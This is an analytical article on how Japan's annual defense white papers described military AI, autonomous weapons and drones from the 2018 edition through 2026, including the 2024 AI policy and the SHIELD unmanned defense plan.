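# Military AI in Japan's Defense White Papers

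## What the white papers are and what they said before 2019

*Defense of Japan* (防衛白書, "defense white paper") is the annual public report of Japan's Ministry of Defense. It describes the military situation around Japan and what the ministry and the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces, did over the past year. Each edition covers much the same subjects, so comparing editions shows when the ministry's account of a subject changed. Its account of artificial intelligence (AI) has changed a good deal since the 2018 edition, whose technology section listed AI among the things foreign armed forces were pursuing. By 2026, AI was part of Japan's own plans.

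Yasuhiro Nakasone started the white paper series in 1970 as head of the Defense Agency, which became the Ministry of Defense in 2007. Much of the public was still hostile to the SDF at the time. In his foreword to *Defense of Japan 2020*, defense minister Taro Kono recalled Nakasone's conviction that no country can defend itself without the understanding and support of its people. The second edition came out in 1976 and the series has been annual since, so *Defense of Japan 2024* was the fiftieth edition.

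The Minister's Secretariat, the ministry's central office, compiles the text. The government's data catalogue lists it as the author in the entry for the 2017 edition, Japan Ministry of Defense's *平成29年版防衛白書* (2017). The intended readers are the general public, experts at home and abroad, and foreign defense officials, according to the ministry's briefing slides, Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和７年版防衛白書について* (2025). The slides describe the contents as the ministry's own understanding of events. Each edition covers one fiscal year, April to March, plus a few important events up to May, so events in the summer of publication are left to the next year's edition.

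The defense minister takes each edition to the Cabinet. Minoru Kihara reported the 2024 edition at a Cabinet meeting on 12 July that year, according to Jiji Press' *中国軍、太平洋で活動活発化 北朝鮮の核開発「質的向上」* (2024). Stars and Stripes' *Strengthening US-Japan alliance more important than ever, defense report says* (2018) describes the Cabinet approving the 2018 edition on 28 August. Either way, this step gives the text the government's backing but does not make it a policy decision.

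Part I of every recent edition covers the world outside Japan, including the United States, China, the Korean Peninsula, Russia, and cross-border problems such as military technology. The later parts cover Japan's own policy, its alliance with the United States, its equipment, and its research. For AI, this division matters more than any single phrase because it separates what the ministry had noticed abroad from what it was doing or meant to do itself.

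The Cabinet set defense policy in the National Defense Program Guidelines until December 2022, when the National Defense Strategy replaced them as one of the Three Strategic Documents that the Cabinet adopted together. The white papers follow such documents closely. The ministry's slides on the 2019 edition, Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和元年版防衛白書の概要について* (2019), present it as the first since the new Guidelines, and the edition opens with a feature on them. The ministry's outline of the 2023 edition, Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和５年版防衛白書について* (2023), lists a new chapter on the National Security Strategy, which the Cabinet had adopted the previous December.

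Wording can also change for reasons other than a new strategy. The 2013 edition was the first after the Liberal Democratic Party returned to power. Uemura's (植村) history of the white papers, *防衛白書の変遷*, shows that this edition replaced "dynamic defense force", a concept of the previous government, with the Japan–US security arrangements in the title of Part II. In 2021 the ministry wrote for the first time that stability around Taiwan matters to Japan's security, after mentioning only the shifting military balance the year before. Jiji Press' *「台湾情勢の安定」初明記 中国海警、国際法に違反* (2021) attributed the stronger language to recent tension. Journalists even interpret the order of lists. When South Korea fell from second to fourth among Japan's security partners after the United States, Jiji Press ran the headline *Japan Lowers Priority of S. Korea in Annual Defense Report* (2019). Reading an official text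 this closely is reasonable, but the wording alone seldom shows whether a strategy, a minister or an event caused a change.

### How to read the hedges

Much of Part I relies on foreign announcements, press reports and other people's forecasts, which the Japanese text marks with its sentence endings. The technology section of the 2018 edition, Japan Ministry of Defense's *軍事科学技術と防衛生産・技術基盤をめぐる動向* (2018), uses most of the usual endings. For China's long-distance quantum-encrypted link with Austria, the ministry writes としている ("states that"), attributing the claim of success to China. It uses 伝えられている ("it is reported") for successful railgun tests and 指摘されている ("it is pointed out") for opinions and predictions, in both cases without naming the source.

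The last of these matters most for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和2年版防衛白書* (2020), the sentence on whether autonomous drones could develop into LAWS ends in 指摘されている. The official English version opens the same sentence with "Some have argued", which suggests a debate with people on one side of it. The Japanese is more neutral and reports only that the possibility has been raised.

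A sentence that attributes a view to others is good evidence that officials thought the view worth repeating to the public, but not that they held it. When the ministry gives its own view, it states it without attribution. On a single page, the 2018 edition states directly that major military powers attach importance to AI, but attributes to others the view that drones may become lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

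### AI, autonomy and unmanned assets

Governments have no agreed definition of AI. In defense writing it usually means machines that do what would normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, predicting or choosing an action. The ministry uses "unmanned assets" to mean aircraft, vessels and vehicles without a crew on board. The term does not specify who or what controls them. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine carries out its task without instructions from a person.

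When a crew on the ground flies a drone over a radio link, watches the camera picture and fires the missile, the drone is unmanned, but people make every important decision. The drone is autonomous if the crew gives it only a search area and a description of enemy vehicles, and it plans its route, searches and recognises a vehicle by itself. If it then attacks without human approval, it is a lethal autonomous weapon.

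Real systems fall in between. In 2018, for example, the ministry mentions Sea Hunter, an American submarine-tracking ship that can reportedly sail for months and thousands of kilometres without a crew while people on shore monitor it constantly. It steers itself, but that alone does not make it a LAWS.

A weapon does not need AI to pick its own target. Landmines do so without it, as did the German torpedoes of the Second World War that homed on sound. AI widens the range of situations in which a machine can choose. Ueno (上野, 2019), in *ロボット兵器の自律性に関する一考察*, a paper in the journal of the Maritime SDF's staff college, writes that the merger with AI is moving robotic weapons from automation to autonomy. Yoshida (吉田, 2020), in *自律型致死兵器システムの規制をめぐる最近の動向*, defines LAWS as military robots that search for and engage targets independently, under AI control. There is no internationally agreed definition.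 Kawaguchi (川口), in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察*, published in the bulletin of the ministry's research institute in December 2016, explained that one reason was that LAWS did not yet exist, so states discussing them had no common example to refer to. Their components did exist, and most were dual-use, meaning that civilian industry also wanted them.

### Why the subject came late

Dual-use technology was a sensitive subject in Japan. Universities and laboratories had worked for the war effort until 1945. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, founded a year earlier to represent the country's scientists, resolved never to take part in research for the purpose of war. In 1967 it issued a second statement, against science for military purposes. Neither statement was legally binding, but for decades most academic researchers avoided defense work, and the defense establishment had little to do with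 the places where computer science was advancing.

Exceptions included a 1983 paper on navigation with AI search methods by a researcher at the Defense Agency's technical institute. In 1990 two other authors, writing about systems for crewed aircraft, observed that the United States was funding military AI through its Strategic Computing Program, while Japanese work went mainly into industrial uses. That was still broadly true in March 2017, when the government drew up its first national AI strategy. The action plan that followed involved seven ministries, including transport and agriculture, but not defense.

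By then the ministry was trying to close the gap. The Guidelines of December 2013 called for closer ties with universities and for the use of civilian technology in defense, and in fiscal year 2015 the ministry began to offer research grants by open competition. The first round drew 109 applications, 58 of them from universities and similar institutions. The second drew 44, after controversy in the press, and the third drew 104. In March 2016 the Science Council met with outside experts to discuss academic participation in the grants, the only topic listed in the meeting's record, Science Council of Japan's *デュアルユースに関する有識者等との意見交換会* (2016).

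The 2018 edition's section on research, Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛装備・技術に関する諸施策* (2018), shows how delicate the subject was. In it, the ministry promises that grant holders may publish all their results, that it will not classify those results, and that it will not give researchers any secrets. The section also lists the 14 projects chosen in fiscal 2017, which deal with hypersonic flight, lasers, batteries, adhesives and heat-resistant coatings. None is about AI. The first AI project came a year later, when Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was chosen to do basic research on how a very small number of people might handle problems together with AI.

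The reluctance helps explain why the ministry had so much more to report about foreign military AI than about its own. It does not explain everything, because the deep-learning methods behind the current interest in AI were new in the mid-2010s and other countries' armed forces were only beginning to work out what to do with them.

### The 2014 to 2018 editions

In the 2014 and 2015 editions, the pages on military science and technology are about information technology, networked warfare and drones. The 2018 edition's technology section still begins with networked warfare. Satellites and drones gather information about enemy forces, a network shares it, and a distant headquarters, which keeps command, can then direct accurate fire at a target within a very short time.

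The section mentioned AI by 2018 at the latest. The ministry writes that major countries with highly modernised forces attach importance to more destructive weapons, precision guidance, information systems, unmanned technology, AI, big data analysis, and hypersonic flight. AI appears only once more in the section, in a footnote on the "Third Offset Strategy", the American plan to preserve a military lead through new technology. There the ministry reports an example that the United States gives in that plan, "deep learning" machines that sift large amounts of data for early signs of a cyberattack. (Deep learning trains layered networks of simple computing units on many examples.) The footnotes on railguns, lasers and hypersonic missiles are all longer than this one.

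LAWS appear in a different footnote, on unmanned vehicles. It sorts these vehicles into air, ground and sea types, then reports a view that they may develop from machines operated by people into fully autonomous ones, "so-called" LAWS. It adds that states are discussing such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but does not mention AI. Officials almost certainly knew of the link between AI and LAWS, since Kawaguchi had explained it in the research institute's bulletin in 2016. The white paper, however, presents LAWS as a possible last stage in the development of drones, and AI as a separate item a few words further along the list.

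Nearly all the examples of advanced research come from the United States, and most of those from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon: small drones that an aircraft launches and recovers in flight, the uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, and a long-range anti-ship missile that works under jamming. The section also notes that the Islamic State group was using drones for reconnaissance and attack. It does not cover Japan's own research.

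In Part III, the ministry already speaks of "game changers", technologies that could transform future battles, and says that the United States and others are hurrying to develop them. It responded with a Defense Technology Strategy in August 2016 and a published forecast of what would be usable in equipment over roughly the next 20 years. The forecast covers 57 technologies for future equipment and 21 more at the stage of basic research, from which the ministry drew four priorities: unmanned systems, "smart" and networked systems, high-power energy, and better performance from existing equipment. The section does not mention AI by name, but AI belongs to the second priority, since Japan Ministry of Defense slides on the forecast list it under "smartification". The same slides put autonomy and the control of swarms under unmanned technology, for missions that are "dangerous, dirty, dull, deep",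 and give the example of a large underwater vehicle that would operate by itself for long periods in support of submarines.

According to Yamaguchi (2026), the ministry began trying to bring AI into the SDF in the mid-2010s, but these efforts gained real momentum only from 2024. The 2018 white paper said that foreign powers valued military AI, but readers would have had to guess from the word "smart" that Japan was looking into it too.

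The white paper covered AI before the strategy did, although it usually follows the strategy. The ministry included AI in its survey of foreign technology in August 2018, when the 2013 Guidelines, which do not mention AI, were still in force. The Cabinet adopted the first Guidelines to refer to AI about four months later, in December 2018.

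## The 2019 to 2021 editions: AI among the game-changing technologies

### The origin of "game-changing"

When the Cabinet included AI among game-changing technologies in the Guidelines in December 2018, the ministry had been using the phrase for at least two years. The ministry's *Defense Technology Strategy* (2016) refers several times to technology that "can be a game changer" and says that other countries were hurrying to turn such technology into equipment. According to the strategy, China was developing hypersonic weapons, stealth fighters, unmanned aircraft and anti-satellite weapons, while the United States was researching high-energy, autonomous and high-speed strike weapons. The ministry wanted to spare Japan a surprise like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which a footnote recalls and which caught the United States unprepared.

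AI is not on the list but appears later, with robotics and information technology, as a field that moves too fast for the ministry's usual way of developing equipment. The proposed remedy is to build one prototype after another in short cycles, as private companies do, and to have engineers test new ideas with the people who would use them.

Undated slides from the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment, list "AI + Robotics" and "AI + Various sensors" as examples of fields that might produce game-changing technology "with minimum investments", because private companies were already developing them.

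The ministry had good reason to look for inexpensive options. A chart in the 2019 white paper's research section, *Reinforcing Technology Base*, puts Japan's defense research spending in fiscal 2018 at about 104 billion yen, or 2.2 percent of defense expenditure. The United States figure is about 6 trillion yen, or 9.3 percent of American defense expenditure. South Korea had spent more than three times as much as Japan the year before.

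The Guidelines, the Cabinet's *平成31年度以降に係る防衛計画の大綱について* (2018), are easy to misread on this point. In their survey of the world outside Japan, they report in one Japanese sentence that other countries are concentrating on developing weapons that use potentially game-changing technology and are also researching autonomous unmanned weapon systems equipped with AI. The conjunction とともに ("along with") only sets the two activities side by side, and nothing in the grammar makes the AI weapons an example of the game changers. The Cabinet also uses "development" for the game changers but only "research" for the AI weapons. The English summary in the 2019 white paper, the ministry's *Content of the National Defense Program Guidelines for FY2019 and Beyond*, makes the separation plainer by splitting the sentence in two.

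Nineteen pages later, however, the Cabinet does call AI a potential game changer. In the part on Japan's technology base, it promises concentrated investment in important technologies, including 人工知能等のゲーム・チェンジャーとなり得る最先端技術, "cutting-edge technologies, such as artificial intelligence, that could become game changers". AI is the only example it names. A page earlier, the Cabinet more modestly proposes using AI and similar technology to let the SDF manage with fewer people, because Japan's population is shrinking and ageing and the SDF urgently needs recruits.

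The 2019 white paper follows the same pattern. The technology section in Part I does not call AI or anything else game-changing, but Part IV, where the ministry describes its own research, twice names AI as a potentially game-changing technology. The corresponding section of the 2018 edition mentioned game changers but not AI, so this part of the white paper first linked the two in 2019, in the first edition after the new Guidelines.

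The term "game changer" appears often, but its meaning is not fully settled. A glossary box in Part IV defines game changers as technologies that could "drastically change military balance in the future", while a page earlier the ministry writes of technology that will "completely transform combat aspects". These claims differ because a technology that every major power acquires may transform combat without changing the military balance much.

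Japan's own AI projects were modest. In a sheet on grants awarded in fiscal 2019 and 2020, the ministry writes that it too considers AI a possible game changer and needs to put it to use in defense early. Its example of applied research is software meant to reduce surveillance units' workload by identifying objects in radar images, a task that takes skilled operators. The basic research grants went to projects such as swarm control, a learning system that searches for software flaws by feeding programs unexpected input, automated reasoning about cyberattacks, and the analysis of electron-microscope images. The ministry's longer-term plan of August 2019 also quotes the Cabinet on AI. The ministry organized that plan by military task, with headings such as underwater defense, cyber defense and long-range missiles, so AI appears in it as a means of carrying out those tasks.

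### From AI drones to AI technology

AI was considerably more prominent in Part I in 2019 than in 2018, when it appeared as one item in a list and an example in a footnote. The 2019 technology section, the ministry's *Trends Concerning Military Science and Technology*, opens its review of advanced weapons with the heading "AI Autonomous Drones", ahead of hypersonic weapons, railguns, lasers and quantum technology. The ministry explains that a drone can operate more flexibly if AI enables it to recognise what the enemy is doing and notice when the battle changes.

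The 2018 edition had already covered the small American drones that an aircraft launches and recovers in flight, and Sea Hunter, a ship for tracking submarines. The ministry presented them that year as advances in unmanned technology and in 2019 as examples of AI. Both do depend on software that steers without a crew, but part of the apparent growth of military AI between these two editions comes from relabeling known projects.

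The Chinese examples were new. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation showed a swarm of 119 fixed-wing drones in June 2017 and one of 200 in May 2018. The ministry saw the achievement as getting so many aircraft to keep their distance from one another. It also mentions the Caihong-7, a prototype combat drone that China exhibited in November 2018 and that is described as capable of advanced autonomous flight. The Russian examples are Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, and Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone that first flew in August 2019. The ministry does not explain how much AI either one uses.

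Only one item in the section is about AI that helps a person make decisions. The ministry writes in a footnote to the Caihong-7 passage that China is reportedly planning an AI system to support the commanders of its nuclear-powered submarines.

By 2020 this had moved into the main text. In that year's version of the section, also titled *Trends Concerning Military Science and Technology*, the ministry renamed the opening heading "AI Technology" and gave drones only part of the space. AI had already come first in the 2019 review, but the ministry now expected it to affect command and decision-making, data processing and cyber operations as well as unmanned vehicles. The general introduction also listed AI first among the technologies that major countries were pursuing. In 2019 unmanned technology had come first, followed by "autonomous technology leveraging" AI.

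The section also treats AI as a matter of national policy. The 2019 edition already covered China's plan to become a global centre of AI innovation by 2030 and the Pentagon's strategy, including its promise to use AI lawfully and ethically. The ministry adds the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to coordinate its AI work, and Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019. It also cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

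The ministry distinguishes between two kinds of command software. One presents data from many sensors in a form people can grasp, and the other offers a commander a choice of actions. The main example is the American Advanced Battle Management System, which went through demonstration tests in December 2019. According to the ministry, the system links different military systems in a network, uses AI to analyse the data they collect, and gives combat troops quick access to the results. This extends the networked warfare with which the technology section had begun in 2018. AI now does some of the work between the sensor and the headquarters, where there had come to be more data than people could read.

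The passage on drones is more concrete than the previous year's. The ministry cites the first flight test of the X-61A, one of the small American drones designed to be launched and recovered in the air, which flew for more than 90 minutes in November 2019. It no longer mentions the Chinese swarm of 119 drones but still mentions the one of 200, and adds that conventional air defenses would probably struggle against such attacks. Two pages later, it describes a possible defense, a microwave weapon that reportedly dealt with 33 drones, two or three at a time, in a US Army drill.

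A full-page column covers drones that fly with crewed aircraft. They would scout ahead, take on the most dangerous tasks, and propose tactics to the pilot, who would otherwise have to direct each of them. The ministry gives three main examples:

| Drone | Country | What the ministry reports in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| XQ-58A Valkyrie | United States | 9.4 metres long, needs no runway, reportedly costs several million dollars; fourth flight in January 2020 |
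| S-70 Okhotnik | Russia | Flew with a crewed Su-57 fighter for about 30 minutes in September 2019 and reportedly passed it targeting information |
| Boeing Airpower Teaming System | Australia | In development, to fly with F-35A fighters and E-7A early warning aircraft |

The phrase "game-changing" also appears here, describing what the US Air Force hopes to get from the Valkyrie at low cost.

The column also describes Japan's own research, which is more unusual for Part I. The ministry writes that it has continued research on teaming drones with crewed aircraft since 2016, when it published a plan for unmanned aircraft, and that this work could help automate command and gather and judge information faster. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Japan's defence tech rise on show at ATLA symposium*, Japan had carried out initial tests of one crewed combat aircraft with several drones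 by the time of ATLA's 2025 technology symposium.

The English editions are translations and contain errors. The 2019 edition puts the far end of China's quantum-encrypted link in Australia, which the 2020 edition corrects to Austria. The change from "drones" to "unmanned vehicles" between the two editions may therefore reflect only the translation. The new heading and the new material on command are more significant, because a translator would not have added them.

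### Lethal autonomous weapons and the year 2040

In the 2018 edition, LAWS appeared in a footnote on unmanned vehicles, and the footnote did not mention AI. In 2019 the ministry moved them into the main text and connected them with AI. It writes that, in the view of some people, LAWS could emerge from drones that use AI and act on their own. It adds that states are discussing such weapons under the CCW, with attention to their characteristics, the human element and international law.

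The 2020 wording is almost the same. The sentence refers to "autonomous unmanned vehicles" instead of drones and no longer mentions AI, but the ministry explains a little earlier that such vehicles combine unmanned technology with AI. In both years the ministry attributes the prediction to unnamed others and leaves out Japan's own position, which Japanese diplomats were presenting in Geneva. Moving LAWS out of the footnotes therefore made them more visible without committing the ministry to any view of them.

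The 2019 edition adds that some people say unmanned aircraft "would not become as autonomous as human pilots until 2040". The 2020 edition repeats this with slight changes. Neither edition gives a source for the claim or a reason for the date.

A drone that could not replace a pilot could still be a LAWS, because a weapon can select and attack a target with far less autonomy than a pilot has, as landmines do. The remark's placement therefore makes it read as false reassurance that, although drones may turn into LAWS, the technology is twenty years away.

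As a forecast about air combat, it was soon outdated. In August 2020, a month after that year's edition came out, a program from the American company Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no fighter can count on having in real combat. But in September 2023 AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range practice combat, again with a pilot aboard.

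A pilot also has to interpret orders, decide whether an unclear contact is hostile, and judge whether an attack is lawful. None of these trials tested all of that, and someone in the cockpit could always take over. The ministry's wording doesn't make clear whether the unnamed forecasters meant the whole job or only combat flying, so the date is much less informative than it looks. 2040 may prove about right for the whole job, but it was off by about seventeen years for combat flying.

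The same pages in both editions also report American plans to put railguns, which fire projectiles by electromagnetic force, on warships by 2025. The US Navy halted its railgun program in 2021 and had put none on a warship by the end of 2025. Japan continued its own work, and ATLA fired a railgun from a ship in 2023. The 2019 edition also repeats a Russian claim that the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle would enter deployment that year, and the 2020 edition reports Russia's announcement that it had. The Avangard date came from the government that controlled the program, while the 2040 date had no such backing. Three forecasts are too few to show whether the ministry tended towards alarm or caution, but they are a good reason to check the source of each date.

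### The 2021 edition

The ministry introduced the next edition to the public without featuring AI. In the pamphlet version, *Defense of Japan 2021* (2021), defense minister Nobuo Kishi's foreword covers China's new coast guard law, North Korea's missiles, the alliance with the United States and cooperation with other partners, but does not mention AI. The pamphlet's opening features cover the same subjects, then the SDF's work during the pandemic and ten years of disaster relief since the 2011 earthquake.

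The first feature on technology covers space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which the ministry introduces using the examples of weather forecasts, map apps and mobile phones. This follows the order of priorities in the 2018 Guidelines, which were still in force. The Cabinet had called superiority in those three domains vital to Japan and planned specialist units for space and cyberspace. It had also promised to invest in AI, but planned no AI unit and set no target date.

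## The 2022 to 2026 editions: AI in Japan's own forces

### Ukraine and the 2022 strategy

In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ministry gave the war its own chapter in the white paper, mostly about the course of the invasion and its effect on the international order. The ministry argued that if other countries tolerated the invasion, governments elsewhere, including in Asia, might conclude that they too could change borders by force. The English pamphlet of the latest edition, the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), repeats this argument, but by then the ministry had also drawn many lessons about drones and AI.

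The National Defense Strategy of December 2022 describes "new ways of warfare" in which an attacker combines mass missile strikes with information warfare, unmanned assets, and attacks in space and cyberspace. The Cabinet considered responding to such attacks a major challenge in building up Japan's forces.

The strategy has seven priorities: long-range "stand-off" missiles, air and missile defense, unmanned defense, operations across several domains, command and intelligence, mobility and civil protection, and the ability to keep fighting. The Cabinet mentions AI as a means of improving unmanned assets, command and intelligence, and the advice that commanders receive, rather than as a separate priority.

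The Cabinet argues that unmanned equipment is often cheaper than crewed equipment, limits casualties and can operate for long periods. It adds that unmanned assets could be a game changer when combined with AI and crewed equipment. In 2018 its example of a possible game changer was AI itself. The Defense Buildup Program, adopted on the same day, set aside about one trillion yen for unmanned defense over five years.

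The next three white papers follow the strategy closely. In the 2024 edition's survey of foreign technology, Japan's Ministry of Defense again lists AI as a possible game changer, along with quantum technology and next-generation communications. The ministry says these technologies deserve attention because they could make decisions faster and more accurate, and because they could help armed forces operate with fewer people, which it calls a major need for future defense. Although the survey is about other countries, the second reason reflects Japan's own shortage of recruits.

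In the 2025 edition's foreword, the Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) lists unmanned defense among the capabilities it is strengthening. FlightGlobal reported that the edition also included a plan to buy six small shipborne drones in fiscal 2025. The ministry did not name the model, but the American company Shield AI said Japan had chosen its V-Bat, which takes off and lands vertically.

### The 2024 AI policy

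Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first AI policy in July 2024, the same month as that year's white paper. The policy gives the same two reasons as the strategy: new ways of fighting and a shrinking, ageing population. It also cites foreign examples, including an American program to use AI in command systems and China's reported work on AI for unmanned assets. With the policy, the ministry aimed to stop the three services from running unconnected projects and to tell the public, companies and foreign partners what it intended.

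The ministry limits the policy to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules people have written. It considers AI worth using only when people have already identified the problem, a correct answer (or what looks like one) exists, AI can solve the problem, and there is enough good data to learn from. The data condition does not always apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

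With these conditions in mind, the ministry chose seven fields:

- **Finding and identifying targets:** sorting radar tracks and images from satellites and aircraft.
- **Intelligence:** collecting and analysing material from the internet, radio signals and other sensors.
- **Command:** improving targeting and offering commanders possible courses of action.
- **Logistics:** predicting demand for parts and repairs, and planning transport.
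- **Unmanned assets:** controlling the craft, helping them choose actions, and coordinating them with crewed equipment.
- **Cybersecurity:** detecting unusual behaviour and protecting the ministry's own AI from attack.
- **Office work:** automating routine tasks so that staff have time for work that needs more judgment.

The ministry acknowledges that AI is less useful in situations without precedent, because it learns from data, and that it cannot work out for itself what problem needs solving. Its accuracy also falls when it is used on data that differ from its training data. The ministry also cites the risks of error, bias and misuse, and concludes that AI should support human judgment and that people must stay involved.

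These limits matter less in radar surveillance and equipment repair, which produce large amounts of similar data every day and where someone can usually check later whether the AI was right. An invasion of Japan would produce situations that no SDF commander has faced, and two competent commanders might disagree about the right response. Judged by the ministry's own conditions, AI is better suited to peacetime surveillance and maintenance than to advising a commander in war, which is one of the uses the ministry most wants. The ministry also suggests using AI in simulations, which could supply some of the missing experience, but their value would depend on how accurate their assumptions about the enemy are.

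The ministry also admitted that it had lacked adequate arrangements for using data and had not started building a data platform for AI until fiscal 2023. Some work was still done on paper, and the services and agencies had built separate information systems. The ministry needed people to prepare data, adapt AI models and lead projects, and thought it unrealistic to expect SDF members to do all of this. It promised separate guidelines for research on AI-equipped weapons, which followed in 2025.

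### The 2026 edition

Defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi presented the 2026 edition to the Cabinet on 4 August. It was the first under prime minister Sanae Takaichi. The Japanese version is 598 pages long, according to *Assessing Japan's 2026 Defence White Paper* by MP-IDSA, an Indian defense research institute. News coverage focused on drones and AI, as in Jiji Press' *Japan Sees Urgent Need to Prepare for New Ways of Warfare* (2026) and ABC News' *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare* (2026).

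Part I has a new chapter, "Trends in New Ways of Warfare". It begins with Ukraine, where both sides use large numbers of cheap drones against expensive equipment and infrastructure, often together with missiles and shells. The ministry then writes that "decision-making using AI and networks has accelerated". In 2019 and 2020 it mostly reported foreign plans and other people's forecasts, but here it states as fact that AI has already changed the pace of a war.

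Much of this comes from the Japan Ministry of Defense's December 2025 analysis of the war. Its slides covered massed drones, AI data processing, faster decisions, and how quickly both sides replace tactics and equipment.

The illustrated edition for general readers, Japan Ministry of Defense's *令和8年版 防衛白書* (2026), explains how AI speeds up decisions in Ukraine. AI analyses data from networked camera drones and satellites, so commanders quickly learn, for example, the situation of their units. The ministry described a similar American system in 2020, but that example came from demonstration tests.

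The illustrated edition also shows how quickly equipment goes out of date. Once drones became common, both armies began to jam their radio links. The next step was to steer drones through thin optical cables, some tens of kilometres long, which jamming does not affect. A ministry that takes many years to develop a weapon would struggle to keep up. Japan's defense ministry had already raised this concern about AI in 2016.

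In the same chapter, the ministry writes that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) and other AI-generated videos and images have become a more serious threat in information warfare. In separate slides from June 2026, it gives the example of a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to call for surrender. Ukraine quickly denied it, but the ministry writes that the video still caused some confusion and distrust for a time. In Japan, the Defense Intelligence Headquarters has the central role in countering such operations.

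The later parts of the white paper apply the same ideas to Japan. The ministry says it is building a system that uses AI to process information from camera drones and other sources, so that commanders can decide faster and more accurately than an opponent. It calls this advantage "decision superiority", a term from the 2022 strategy. The picture beside this passage in the illustrated edition is AI-generated, according to a note on the page.

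The phrase "new ways of warfare" also has a second meaning now. In Part I it describes how Russia and Ukraine fight. In a passage that MP-IDSA quotes from the part on industry, the ministry says it wants Japan to achieve "uniquely Japanese new ways of warfare". That part is new; the ministry previously covered the defense industry in a single chapter.

One example in the illustrated edition is a security company's drone that uses AI to detect and follow intruders. The company had nearly finished developing the technology for civilian use when ATLA tested it for defense, and the results were then used in the civilian product. This example would have been awkward in 2018, when the ministry was still reassuring academics about its research grants. The ministry presents it as a benefit to the economy as well as to defense. It makes a similar appeal on the cover, with a manga-style drawing of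 young people in a futuristic city (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

### SHIELD

The most concrete plan in the 2026 edition is SHIELD, short for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense. Japan would use large numbers of cheap unmanned assets, together with long-range missiles, to stop an invading force at sea or on the coast. The ministry lists ten types:

| Type | Service | Task |
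|---|---|---|
| Modular aerial drone | Ground | Surveillance and intelligence; easy to assemble and repair |
| Small attack drone I | Ground | Strikes landed vehicles; one person can carry it |
| Small attack drone II | Ground | Circles near remote islands and strikes boats |
| Small attack drone III | Ground | Circles over distant seas and strikes warships |
| Ship-launched drone | Maritime | Strikes enemy vessels |
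| Small ship-based drone | Maritime | Gathers intelligence and can strike enemy vessels |
| Anti-ship drone | Air | Flies long distances and strikes enemy vessels |
| Radar site defense drone | Air | Strikes drones approaching radar sites |
| Small multi-purpose surface vessel | Ground and Maritime | Strikes vessels by ramming them or launching a drone |
| Small multi-purpose underwater vehicle | Ground | Detects enemy vessels and gathers intelligence |

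Eight of the ten types of craft can attack. None of the descriptions mentions AI, although in several the craft "detect, identify and strike" a target, and the 2024 policy includes AI for controlling unmanned assets. The descriptions give each type's purpose but not how much of the work its software does.

The reasoning comes largely from the war in Ukraine. In slides from March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense notes that Ukraine has destroyed Russian ships and bombers with cheap, expendable drones, and that reconnaissance drones have made troop movements at the front visible to both sides. The other reason is Japan's falling population, and the ministry calls the need for unmanned defense urgent. According to the same slides, SHIELD is due within fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, and the fiscal 2026 budget contains 100.1 billion yen for unmanned assets. That is about one percent of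 the whole defense budget for 2026, which is a little over 9 trillion yen.

Ukraine's example may not fully apply to Japan. Many Ukrainian drones fly short distances over land from near the front. Japan would have to store, launch and control its drones across a long chain of islands, and drones meant for distant seas would need more range and probably more expensive communications. This could make it harder to keep SHIELD cheap, though drones would still put fewer SDF members at risk than crewed ships and aircraft.

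### The war with Iran and the new strategy

The ministry studied a second war after fighting began in February 2026 between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other, and it published its analysis on 4 September. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry concluded that combining many drones with AI had become an established way of fighting. It discussed how the US military used AI to select targets and means of attack, and warned that the SDF must not fall behind the US in decision-making speed.

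The aim in the white paper was to decide faster than an opponent, but here the ministry was also worried about keeping up with American forces. Japan relies on close coordination with them, and slow Japanese headquarters could delay joint operations or have to accept American decisions without time to examine them.

In its assessment of the white paper, MP-IDSA drew a different lesson from the wars in Iran and Ukraine. It argued that they show how a military superpower can get stuck in a war against a smaller but determined enemy, and that Japan may be choosing its lessons selectively. The American campaign against Iran did not produce a quick settlement, though fast targeting may help win battles. The two sides agreed to suspend attacks in April and had announced a memorandum on ending hostilities by June, but Jiji still described the conflict as ongoing in September.

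The ministry said it would use the analysis in revising the Three Strategic Documents. It had begun preparing in October 2025, when it set up a headquarters under the minister to discuss new versions. AI was more prominent in the ministry's August 2026 budget request, which listed nine priorities, with AI first and unmanned assets second. The fiscal 2026 budget (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026) had placed AI measures under "Common Infrastructure", along with research and the defense industry. The new request put them under the response to new ways of warfare, beside missiles and drones.

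ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) reported that the request was 8.9 trillion yen and that officials expected it to rise significantly once the new documents were ready. Sina Military's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026), relaying a Kyodo report, described AI as the core of the planned buildup and reported that the draft Defense Buildup Program included more than 50,000 unmanned assets. That number could still change before the Cabinet adopts the program.

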